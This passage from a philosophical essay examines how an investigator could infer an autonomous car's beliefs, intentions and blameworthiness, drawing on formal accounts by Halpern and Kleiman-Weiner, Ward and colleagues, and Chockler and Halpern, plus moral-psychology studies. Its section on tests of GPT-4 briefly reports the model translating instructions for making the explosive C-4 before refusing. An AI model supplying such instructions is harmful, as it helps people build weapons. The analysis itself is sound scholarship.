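Even if the measures work, they will give the mistaken avoider and the informed harmer the same scores when both cars take the same actions in the same circumstances. The account is meant to detect whether an action is intentional, not what the agent intends, so an investigator could learn that the swerve was intentional without learning whether the car meant to hit or miss the pedestrian.

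### A hidden fact or no fact

If beliefs are internal states, there is a fact about what risk the car assigned to swerving, and an engineer might find it by examining the car's learned model. The investigator can't determine it from the policy alone.

If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, she needs to know more about how the car behaves, including what it does when it has new actions available or gets new information. This may be enough to show that the car is a mistaken avoider. But if two interpretations remain equally good whatever the car does, there is no determinate fact about which beliefs it has. On either view, a policy for one narrow MDP doesn't give her a unique answer.

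## Belief as a condition of intention

An investigator who wants to know whether a car meant to hit someone could ignore its beliefs if intention didn't depend on them. Most philosophers think it does. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention*, it is a common view that an intention requires a belief of some sort. There is much less agreement about which belief. There are three main candidates:

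- **Belief in success.** The agent believes that it will do what it intends.
- **Belief that success is possible.** The agent doesn't think that it is bound to fail.
- **Means-end belief.** The agent believes that its action helps to bring about what it intends.

Depending on the account of intention, a car that swerves to hit a pedestrian would have to believe that it will hit the pedestrian, that it might, or that swerving makes a collision more likely.

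### Ten carbon copies

The philosopher Paul Grice defended belief in success. In his example, a man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday and then adds that he may be in prison by Tuesday evening. Grice thought the man should have said that he hoped to go, or that he intended to go if he wasn't in prison. In the strict sense of the word, he thought, people intend only what they are sure they will do. (As *Uncertainty and Intention* points out, Grice put this in terms of acceptance rather than belief.)

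Davidson (1978), in *Intending*, replies that the man's statement was misleading but correct. Adding "if I am not in prison" doesn't solve the problem, because the man might also change his mind, or something else might stop him. He can't list everything that might go wrong, and "I intend to go if nothing prevents me" gives almost no information about what he expects.

In Davidson's best-known counterexample, a man presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He has no confidence that he is succeeding, but if he does succeed, he certainly makes the copies intentionally.

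One could say that the man intends only to *try* to make ten copies. Davidson finds this unnatural, since we would normally say that he is trying to make ten copies and intends to make them. Another response is to weaken the condition, as in a version by Kieran Setiya that Sinhababu (2013) quotes in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. In this version, someone who does a thing intentionally either believes that he is doing it, is more confident of it than he would otherwise be, or does it by doing other things that meet the condition. The man with the carbon paper meets this condition because he makes the copies by pressing hard and believes that he is pressing hard.

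The man also believes that success is possible, and Davidson agrees that nobody can intend what they think is impossible. But this belief doesn't explain why he presses hard, since he might think ten copies were possible even without pressing hard. We also need his means-end belief that pressing hard improves his chances.

The belief that success is possible also doesn't distinguish the cars. The mistaken avoider considers a collision possible, because it thinks swerving carries a 0.1 risk of one. But it lacks the means-end belief, because it thinks braking would be riskier.

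Philosophers still disagree about whether intending to act requires believing that one will act. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, argue that an intention is a belief about what one will do, based on practical reasoning. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, argues that intending always comes with such a belief, but that the belief is not part of the intention. *Uncertainty and Intention* considers people who say "I will probably go to the store", and argues that intending cannot imply both believing that one will act and being committed to acting.

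### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) started much of the modern debate, thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. Someone writing a letter doesn't learn that she is writing it by watching her hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the dispute about intention and belief with how much we know about ourselves.

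The carbon copies are a problem for this view too, because the man has to look at the last sheet to find out whether he has made ten. A defender of Anscombe could reply that the man knows without looking that he is pressing hard, and that this is what he is doing directly. Perhaps a car's record of its own steering commands is a little like this knowledge, since the record exists before any sensor detects the turn. But the record would only show that the car was swerving. Whether the car was also knowingly hitting a pedestrian depends on what it expected the swerve to do.

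### Does Bratman require a good strategy?

Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim that an agent that intends something must believe its acts are a good strategy. They cite Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which only partly supports the claim.

*Uncertainty and Intention* lists that book among the works that argue against requiring belief in success. Bratman makes the weaker demand that a rational agent's plans be consistent with its beliefs, so that it could carry out all of them if those beliefs were true. He also expects a rational agent to settle on the means it believes are necessary. These are standards for planning well, and someone who falls short of them may still have the intention. Neither standard requires the agent to think its means are good.

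Bratman also separates doing something intentionally from intending to do it. In one of his examples, a man plays two linked video games at once, aiming at a target in each. He knows that he can't hit both. If he hits one, Bratman says, he hits it intentionally but didn't intend to hit it. If he had intended to hit it, he would also have intended to hit the other, knowing that he couldn't hit both. If Bratman is right, evidence that an agent did something intentionally isn't always evidence that it intended to do it.

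Davidson's earlier work is a better source for the claim. In a passage quoted in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, he writes that someone who acts for a reason favours actions of a certain kind and believes his action is of that kind. A car that swerves in order to hit someone must therefore believe that swerving is a way of hitting people.

The word "good" is also ambiguous. Suppose the man with the carbon paper puts the chance of ten legible copies at 0.3 if he presses hard and 0.05 if he doesn't. Pressing hard is a poor strategy in that it will probably fail, but it is the best one he has. Only the comparative sense is plausible as a condition of intention, and it is the sense the intention quotient captures. The man's quotient is 1 by his own probabilities, but Cano Córdoba and colleagues calculate it from the true probabilities, and by those, pressing hard might make no difference.

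### Intending and foreseeing

Even the right means-end belief isn't enough for intention. The informed hurrier has the same beliefs as the informed harmer, but for the hurrier a collision is only a foreseen side effect of saving time.

*A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) illustrates the difference with smoking. Suppose that smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and that smokers know this. They would stop if cigarettes no longer gave them pleasure, but would carry on if cigarettes no longer damaged their lungs. They therefore smoke for the pleasure, even though the two effects always occur together.

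Compagno takes this idea from Anscombe. She remarked that we contradict someone's intention if we tell him that what he wants won't happen even if he acts, or that it will happen whether he acts or not. If the informed harmer learned that a collision was certain whatever it did, it would no longer have a reason to swerve, while the hurrier would still have one.

The law sometimes counts side effects as intended. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, which requires the agent to want the result, but they distinguish it from indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what the agent wants. Under this broader notion, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it intends to kill the passengers. Whether the hurrier intends to hit the pedestrian would then depend on whether a risk of 0.9 counts as "almost certain".

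### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a mathematical version of this test. It represents what an agent believes and wants as an epistemic state, consisting of a utility function and probabilities over causal models. A causal model is a set of variables connected by equations. For the car, the variables could be its action, whether there is a collision, and whether there is a delay.

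Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner work out what the agent would have done by assuming that it maximises expected utility, using its own probabilities.

They show with two examples that this rough version isn't enough. In the first, a surgeon performs a risky operation and the patient dies. The surgeon wouldn't have operated if operating couldn't affect whether the patient lived, but he didn't intend the death. In the second, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. He would still have planted it if it could kill only one of them, so by the rough version he intended neither death.

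In the full definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome by an action if three conditions hold:

1. The agent intends to affect the variable in question. This means that if the variable took the value the action would give it whatever the agent did, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent. If the agent has several reasons, the analyst may have to fix several variables together, but only if no smaller group of them is enough.
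2. The agent thinks the action could lead to the outcome, which means giving it a probability above zero.
3. Of all the values of the variable that the agent thinks the action could lead to, this one has the highest expected utility.

The surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, because death fails the third condition. Louis intends both deaths, because he loses his reason for planting the bomb only when the analyst holds both deaths fixed.

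Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention doesn't require the agent to expect success. Suppose the man with the carbon paper values ten copies at 1 and the effort of pressing hard at −0.01. Pressing hard gives him a 0.3 chance of making ten copies, so it is worth 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29 to him. Writing normally gives him a 0.05 chance, so it is worth 0.05. If he had a 0.3 chance either way, writing normally would be worth 0.3 and he would prefer it. He therefore meets the definition of intending to make ten copies, even though he will probably fail. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that ordinary language is sometimes stricter. Someone who buys a lottery ticket meets their definition of intending to win the top prize, but we would normally say that she *hopes* to win it.

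### The five cars

Suppose a harmer values a collision at 1, an avoider values it at −1, and the hurrier cares only about the delay from braking, which it values at −0.5. The car can only swerve or brake. The table shows each action's expected value under the car's own probabilities. In the fourth column, the alternative carries the same risk of a collision as the car's actual choice.

| Car and action | Value of its action | Value of the alternative | Value of the alternative with the collision outcome fixed | What it intends | Intention quotient for a collision |
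|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed harmer, swerves | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | collision | 1 |
| Mistaken avoider, swerves | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | no collision | 1 |
| Informed hurrier, swerves | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | no delay | 1 |
| Mistaken harmer, brakes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | collision | 0 |
| Informed avoider, brakes | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 | no collision | 0 |

For both harmers and both avoiders, fixing the collision outcome makes the alternative as good as the action they chose, so they intend to affect whether there is a collision. The hurrier still prefers to swerve and would be willing to brake only if braking caused no delay.

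The intention quotient agrees with the definition only for the informed harmer and the informed avoider. But the investigator would need to know the car's probabilities and utilities to apply the definition.

A car may also swerve for more than one reason. Suppose the mistaken avoider counts the delay from braking as a loss of 0.05. If only the collision outcome is fixed, braking is worth −0.15 and swerving −0.1, so the car still swerves to save time. If only the delay is fixed, it still swerves to avoid a collision. The car is willing to brake only when both are fixed, so it intends both to miss the pedestrian and to save time.

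### Choices left to the analyst

Even when the analyst knows the agent's epistemic state, she has to decide which alternatives to compare its action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call these the reference set. In one of their examples, a man chooses between two jobs that pay $1,000 each. The first would also impress his girlfriend, and the second would also please his parents. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2, and the effort of working at −1. He takes the first job. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, but compared with taking the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

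The intention quotient has a similar weakness, since it depends on which policies the investigator allows. When there are only two actions, as with the five cars, the investigator has no such choice.

The analyst also has to choose the model's variables, and that choice may depend on what the agent believes. In the "loop" version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits a man and stops before it can reach five others. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

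Compagno objects to assuming that agents maximise utility. He thinks we should first find out from people's behaviour what they are aiming at, and only then ask how rationally they pursue it. To test whether people light fires for heat or for light, he suggests observing whether they still light them when the room is already warm, and whether they still light them when it is already bright.

This test avoids calculating utilities, but Compagno assumes that the action produces the intended effect. He says that if he performed magical rites to stay healthy, his intention would leave no trace in the world. That seems too strong, since if someone performed the rites only when he felt ill, the pattern would show what they were for. But to interpret the pattern, an observer would have to know that he believed in the rites.

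### Subjective intention

Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition but think it sometimes identifies the wrong outcome as intended. In their example, a recommender system shows addictive content so that a user will keep watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is even better for the system, though the system can't cause it. They say that under the earlier definition, the system intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, because this is the best possible outcome. This objection seems to work only if falling asleep is a separate value of the variable, with a higher payoff than watching awake.

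Ward and colleagues' own definition of subjective intention identifies the circumstances in which an agent intends an outcome. It fixes the outcome in just enough circumstances to make an alternative policy as good as the agent's own.

Suppose the informed harmer believes that in 20% of cases a collision will happen whatever it does, in 70% one will happen only if it swerves, and in the other 10% none will happen. Swerving is worth 0.9 to it and braking 0.2. If braking also led to a collision in the 70% of cases where only swerving does, braking would be worth 0.9 too. So the harmer intentionally causes a collision in those cases, but not in the 20% where one would have happened anyway.

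Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that its decision actually causes in its own model of the world. An investigator who has only the environment model can't check this condition either, because it depends on the agent's model.

### Intention without knowing the agent's beliefs

To avoid this difficulty, Ward and colleagues also define intention in terms of behaviour alone. This definition requires more than the agent's policy, so they use a policy oracle, which gives the policy the agent would adopt under each possible intervention in the environment, such as fixing an outcome or changing how one variable depends on another.

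An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it would change its policy once that outcome was fixed, again provided that the analyst fixes no more than necessary. The analyst only needs to know how the agent would respond, not its beliefs or utilities.

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two assumptions:

1. The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention.
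2. The agent chooses its policy over the alternative only if the policy is strictly better.

To prove this, suppose the agent switches to an alternative policy when the investigator fixes the outcome. If it had no subjective intention to cause that outcome, its original policy would still be strictly better, so an optimal agent wouldn't have switched. Conversely, if it did have the intention, the alternative is at least as good as the original once the outcome is fixed. An optimal agent switches if the alternative is better, and the second assumption makes it switch if the two are equally good.

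Suppose the three swerving cars find out about each intervention, and brake unless swerving is strictly better. They would respond as follows:

| Car | No intervention | Its action no longer affects whether there is a collision | Braking no longer causes a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed harmer | swerve | brake | swerve |
| Mistaken avoider | swerve | brake | swerve |
| Informed hurrier | swerve | swerve | brake |

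This is better than the intention quotient because it distinguishes the hurrier from the other two cars. However, the harmer and the mistaken avoider respond in the same way. Their responses show that both swerved because of what they expected to happen to the pedestrian, but not whether each wanted to cause a collision or prevent one. If the investigator then checks the environment model, she will find that swerving usually leads to a collision and conclude that both cars intended it.

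The theorem doesn't justify this conclusion for the mistaken avoider, because that car isn't robustly optimal. It wants to avoid a collision but chooses the action more likely to cause one. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under their assumptions, behavioural intention matches subjective intention with respect to the *correct* causal model.

A complete policy oracle would also cover interventions under which the two cars would act differently, such as making it certain that swerving would miss the pedestrian and braking would hit them. But the investigator must be sure that the intervention has changed the cars' beliefs as well as the outcomes of their actions.

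### Tests on learning agents and a language model

Ward and colleagues (2024) applied the behavioural definition to a learning agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and continued to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with the coin in many different places, went to the coin wherever it was.

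Ward and colleagues conclude that the first agent didn't intend to get the coin, or at least that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. But an agent that wanted the coin and believed that coins appeared only at the end of a level might also have carried on. Ruling this out would require evidence that the agent recognised the coin in its new position.

They also tested GPT-4, a language model released by OpenAI in 2023, by adding a sentence that made an outcome certain and checking whether the meaning of its answer changed:

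| Situation | Added information | GPT-4's response | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 tells them to call for help | An ambulance is on its way | It recommends aspirin, barring an allergy | It intended the user to get help |
| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana" | The user has said "banana" | It stops trying | It intended the user to say "banana" |
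| GPT-4 has the same instructions | The user has said "apple" | It keeps trying | It didn't intend the user to say "apple" |

In another version of the banana game, GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then "banana". Ward and colleagues count the first step as intended too, because it was a means to the second.

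These demonstrations used a model from 2023 and a few short conversations, and they do not measure how often the method is right. They also rely on the claim that GPT-4 adapts well enough to count as approximately robustly optimal. Ward and colleagues say that it is unclear how far this is true of language models.

The definition may give the wrong answer in the last example. A user asks GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it does. When the user adds that they already know how to make C-4, it refuses. Since GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was certain, a simple application of the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make explosives.

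Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it had a false or incomplete picture of what it was doing and didn't intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Or it may have understood their purpose from the start, but the explicit mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, teaching the user may have been intentional.

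The added sentence both made the user's knowledge certain and named the explosive. To separate these changes, one could name C-4 in the request without saying that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, its refusal in the original test would be no evidence that it had meant to teach the user anything.

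## Belief as a condition of blame

People can be to blame for harm they didn't intend. If a driver speeds over a crossing because he is late for work and hits someone, we still blame him, even though he only wanted to get to work. But an investigator who can't tell what a car intended would have the same difficulty showing that it was to blame, because two of the main formal accounts of blame calculate it from the probabilities the agent assigned before it acted.

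*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) distinguishes responsibility, which depends on the facts, from blame, which depends on what the agent thought the facts were. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without the action, 1/(*k* + 1) if *k* other facts would have to change before the outcome depended on it, and 0 if the action is not a cause. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before any one vote decided the result. When the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1.

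The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that the agent expected to have. To calculate it, the analyst works out the agent's degree of responsibility in each situation the agent thought possible before acting, then averages these degrees, weighting each by the probability the agent gave that situation.

### The firing squad

Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has a live bullet and the other nine have blanks, and nobody knows which rifle has the bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

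Responsibility and blame can also come apart completely:

| The marksman's rifle | What he believes | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live bullet | Each rifle is equally likely to have it | 1 | 0.1 |
| Blank | Each rifle is equally likely to have it | 0 | 0.1 |
| Live bullet | His is certainly a blank | 1 | 0 |
| Blank | His is certainly live | 0 | 1 |

All of these men pulled the trigger. Someone who examined the rifles afterwards could fill in the third column but not the fourth.

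In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle that Billy may also be aiming at. She thinks four situations are equally likely: the bottle is already broken, the two rocks will hit it together, hers will hit first, or Billy hasn't thrown. Her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame for breaking the bottle is 5/8.

For a car that swerves and hits a pedestrian, the simplest model has one variable for the action and one for the collision. The car's responsibility is 1 if braking would have prevented the collision and 0 otherwise. Its degree of blame is therefore the probability it gave to swerving causing a collision that braking would prevent. Bellot and colleagues call this quantity harm, so the ranges are the same as before, 0.7 to 0.8 for a car that knows the true risks and 0 to 0.1 for the mistaken avoider.

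### Degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a simpler measure, which needs only the probability of the outcome after each action. They also allow for what the alternative would have cost the agent. Their degree of blameworthiness for an outcome, relative to one alternative, is

(probability after the action − probability after the alternative) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

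They replace the first bracket with 0 if it is negative, and the extra cost with 0 if the alternative would have cost less. The analyst chooses *N*, a number larger than any of the costs, to reflect how much costs should matter, and a larger *N* gives them less weight. If there are several alternatives, the overall degree is the highest degree calculated for any of them.

The cost term accounts for cases such as Bob's. He could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. His inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we don't usually blame people for not sacrificing themselves. If *N* is only slightly larger than the cost of dying, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0.

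The measure applies to one outcome at a time. In another example, six people will die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five of them will still die, and the sixth will die with probability 0.2. If he leaves it alone, his degree is 0 for the five deaths and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth.

Leaving out costs, the five cars have these degrees of blameworthiness for a collision:

| Car and action | Calculation with its own probabilities | Degree | Degree with the true probabilities | What it intends |
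|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed harmer, swerves | 0.9 − 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | collision |
| Mistaken avoider, swerves | 0.1 − 0.6, replaced by 0 | 0 | 0.7 | no collision |
| Informed hurrier, swerves | 0.9 − 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | no delay |
| Mistaken harmer, brakes | 0.6 − 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | collision |
| Informed avoider, brakes | 0.2 − 0.9, replaced by 0 | 0 | 0 | no collision |

The informed harmer and the mistaken avoider have the same policy, but the informed harmer's degree of blame is 0.7 and the mistaken avoider's is 0. An investigator who used the true probabilities instead of the agents' beliefs would blame them equally. She would also clear the mistaken harmer, even though it did what it thought most likely to hit someone.

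The method of Cano Córdoba and colleagues already includes the figures she would get with the true probabilities. For a single decision, the degree of blameworthiness without costs is the probability of a collision after the car's action minus the lowest probability among the available actions, which is also the numerator of the intention quotient. So the same subtraction measures blame if it uses the car's own probabilities, and contributes to a score for intention if it uses those from the environment model.

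The degree of blameworthiness doesn't reveal the intention either, since the informed harmer and the informed hurrier both have a degree of 0.7. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this. By their measure, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy for that one death, though he meant only to save the five. The degree can also be 0 for an agent who intended the outcome. They discuss a case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which Jones poisons Smith, while Black stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith if the poisoning doesn't happen. If Jones were certain that Black would succeed, he would think Smith was going to die whatever he did, so his degree would be 0.

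The cost term also has the odd effect of giving the hurrier less blame the more it values being on time. Suppose the hurrier counts the delay from braking as a loss of 0.5, and the analyst sets *N* at 1. Its degree of blame then falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, half that of the harmer. The analyst can reduce the effect by choosing a larger *N* (with *N* at 10, the degree is about 0.67), but she might prefer to use the cost that the car ought to have assigned to a delay.

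### Learning blame from data

Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, built a system that calculates Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure from recorded decisions and outcomes. They tried it on lung cancer staging, teamwork management and trolley problems. The system learns probabilities from how often each outcome follows each decision in given circumstances. It can infer utilities by assuming that agents make each decision with a probability proportional to its expected utility.

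If the records came from the road, the learned probabilities would approach the true ones, and the mistaken avoider would get 0.7. A user can give the system a different probability for each set of circumstances, which would help with a car that mistook a walking pedestrian for a standing one. But she would have to know the car had made this mistake.

### Beliefs the agent should have had

The mistaken avoider's degree of blameworthiness is 0 when calculated from its own probabilities. This result is hard to accept if the avoider ignored plenty of evidence that swerving was dangerous.

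Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner agree that an agent's own probabilities are sometimes the wrong ones to use for judging blame. A man drinks several beers, drives off and runs over a pedestrian. He may have sincerely thought an accident was unlikely, but this shouldn't reduce his blame. In another example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. The literature he received contained a specific warning, but he was too lazy to read it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. Their formula works with any probabilities, so the analyst can use these instead of his actual ones.

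Chockler and Halpern are more neutral. Their doctor doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and he hasn't checked whether his patient has it, so he is wrong about both the drug's effects and the patient's present state. His degree of blame is 0 given his actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs he would have had after reading the literature and testing the patient. They say that his actual beliefs are the relevant ones for intent, and that a lawyer would have to persuade the court to use the better-informed beliefs for blame. They also mention using the doctor's beliefs after the patient has died, which would make his degree of blame higher because he will then think it more likely that the drug can kill. They say that different legal theories have used each of the three sets of beliefs.

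Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be to blame for what he did in ignorance. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith discussed a doctor who harms a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen, because he hadn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. She called his failure to read it the "benighting act" and the treatment the "unwitting act", and asked whether he is to blame for both or only for the first.

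Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen later developed an argument that would excuse a great many people:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
2. He is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from something he did or failed to do earlier, for which he is to blame.
3. He did that earlier thing either knowing that it was wrong or out of ignorance. If it was out of ignorance, the argument starts again at step 1.

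So people are to blame for wrongdoing only if it traces back to a moment when they knowingly did wrong. Zimmerman concluded that people are to blame for ignorant wrongdoing much less often than we think. Rosen concluded that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame, because we seldom know whether there was such a moment.

Critics usually reject the second step. William FitzPatrick, for example, argued that a person can be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness or arrogance, if we could reasonably have expected him to do better. The lazy doctor may never have thought it was wrong to leave the warning unread, but he could easily have read it, and he knew that patients relied on him.

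Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula can show how much depends on this dispute, though it doesn't settle it. Suppose that when the doctor put the literature aside, he thought there was one chance in a thousand that doing so would lead to a patient's death. Someone who accepts the regress argument will want to start from his own probabilities at that time, which make his degree of blameworthiness for the death 0.001. Suppose also that he would have learned from the literature that the drug kills half of such patients, who would otherwise live. Someone who thinks he simply should have known this will use the beliefs he should have had when he prescribed the drug, which make the degree 0.5.

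The regress argument has a strange result when applied to the mistaken avoider. The car has no benighting act of its own, because it didn't choose its training data or decide which tests to skip. If anyone knowingly did wrong, it was someone who built or approved the car.

### What the car had to go on

The probabilities an agent should have had are not necessarily the true ones. Recall the two cars that saw the same blurred image of a pedestrian who was in fact walking. The first, which began with even odds on *walking* and *standing*, braked. The second, which had driven only where people mostly stand still, swerved. The second car's degree of blameworthiness depends on whose probabilities the investigator uses:

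| Probabilities | Risk of swerving | Risk of braking | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second car's own | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Those of a car that began with even odds | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| The true ones, given that the pedestrian was walking | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The last row seems too harsh, because nobody could have been sure from that image that the pedestrian was walking. Whether the first or second row is fairer depends on whether the car should have allowed for streets unlike the ones it knew.

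To apply this standard, the investigator would have to find out what the car's sensors recorded, what its training covered, and how easily the car could have learned more, for instance by slowing down for a clearer view. She would also have to decide what a reasonable agent would have concluded from this. Neither the policy nor the environment model contains any of it.

In one respect, though, her task is easier than finding out what the car believed, because she can collect sensor logs and training records even if nobody can interpret the car's internal workings. These records may show that any competent system would have recognised the danger, in which case it matters less for this kind of blame whether the car recognised it.

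### How people judge

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary moral judgements depend on belief in the way these formulas require. In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) gave people short stories that independently varied whether the main character believed she was causing harm and whether harm occurred. In one story, as Young and Waytz (2013) retell it, Grace puts white powder in a co-worker's coffee. In the accidental version, the powder is poison from a container labelled "sugar", and the co-worker dies. In the failed-attempt version, Grace thinks the powder is poison, but it is harmless.

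The participants gave more weight to what Grace believed and intended than to what happened. Young and Waytz report that people in such studies almost universally judge the failed attempt morally worse than the accident. Young and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. The right temporoparietal junction, a region associated with thinking about other people's beliefs, responded most strongly to failed attempts, where the participants condemned someone for her belief although no harm had occurred.

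*Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* reports a later experiment with the same four kinds of story, though it isn't a direct replication. Its 27 participants rated how permissible each action was, with higher numbers for more permissible actions:

| | No harm occurs | Harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless intention | 5.86 | 3.48 |
| Harmful intention | 2.32 | 1.29 |

The failed attempt was again rated worse than the accident, at 2.32 against 3.48. But the accident was far from excused, since a bad outcome lowered the rating by 2.38 when the intention was harmless, more than twice as much as when the intention was harmful.

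People also differ in how forgiving they are. Young and Saxe (2009), in *Innocent intentions*, found that forgiveness for accidental harm correlated with differences in brain activity. In *Means to an end*, participants judged two stories in which intention and outcome didn't match, and a third of them judged permissibility by the outcome at least once.

### Belief, desire and outcome

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, separated belief from desire. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. She either thinks or doesn't think that the heat will burn her partner's hand, and either wants or doesn't want this to happen. Then either the metal burns her partner or her partner lets go in time. This makes eight versions of the story, and Cushman wrote eight such stories. Each participant judged one version of each story on a seven-point scale, and 160 people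 answered each question. The table shows how much of the variation between versions each factor explained:

| Question | Belief | Desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief was the most important factor in participants' answers to every question. They thought it was worse for Jenny to expect a burn without wanting it than to want one without expecting it. The informed hurrier and the informed harmer both expect a collision and differ only in whether they want one, so this result partly supports a measure that treats them alike. But desire also affected participants' judgments, especially about punishment.

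The outcome had little effect on Cushman's participants' judgments of wrongness and permissibility, but a considerable effect on their judgments of blame and punishment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure doesn't depend on the outcome, since it uses only probabilities from before the action. The mistaken harmer's degree of blameworthiness is 0.5 whether or not it hits anyone. Their measure of blameworthiness therefore corresponds more closely to what Cushman's participants called wrong than to what they called blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite his results and note that punishment depends partly on what actually happened. They treat causation as a separate part of moral responsibility.

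The participants also gave a little blame to people who caused harm without expecting or wanting any. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, such people get no blame.

In a third experiment, Cushman changed the versions in which no harm occurred, so that Jenny's partner let go in time but then picked up another piece of hot metal and got burned. Whether Jenny had caused the burn explained 56% of the variation in blame, and her belief explained 25%. Judgements of wrongness hardly changed. It seems strange that a failed attempt should deserve less blame because the victim is hurt in some other way. Cushman suggests that when harm occurs, people look for whoever caused it, and if the person they are judging didn't, they may stop before considering her state of mind.

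Cushman tested this explanation with a new story. A runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version the rival is fine, and in the other he dies because the salad already contains hazelnuts, to which he really is allergic. With 200 people per version, 34.5% chose no prison time when the rival died and 19.5% when he didn't. Cushman repeated the test with 100 new people per version and found the same pattern, with 45% and 16%. Among those who chose a prison sentence, its length didn't differ significantly between the versions. Cushman says that the result still needs testing with other stories.

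In all of his stories, Cushman told participants what the character believed. Nobody can tell an investigator what a car believed, and people who have to infer a belief may use the outcome as a clue. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), a review of this research, calls this "backwards inference". A jury that knows a pedestrian died may therefore be too ready to conclude that the car expected it.

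### Mental states in criminal law

Criminal law also makes guilt depend on what the accused believed. Young and Saxe (2011) observe that if a hunter aims at a bird and hits his companion, people generally forgive him and the legal penalties are small. If he aims at his companion, it is murder.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state laws, distinguishes four mental states. For a result such as a death, they apply to the cars roughly as follows:

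| Mental state | What it requires | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to cause the result | Informed harmer |
| Knowledge | He is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it | Informed hurrier, if 0.9 counts as practically certain |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Informed hurrier, if not |
| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk but isn't | Mistaken avoider, if its evidence pointed to the true risks |

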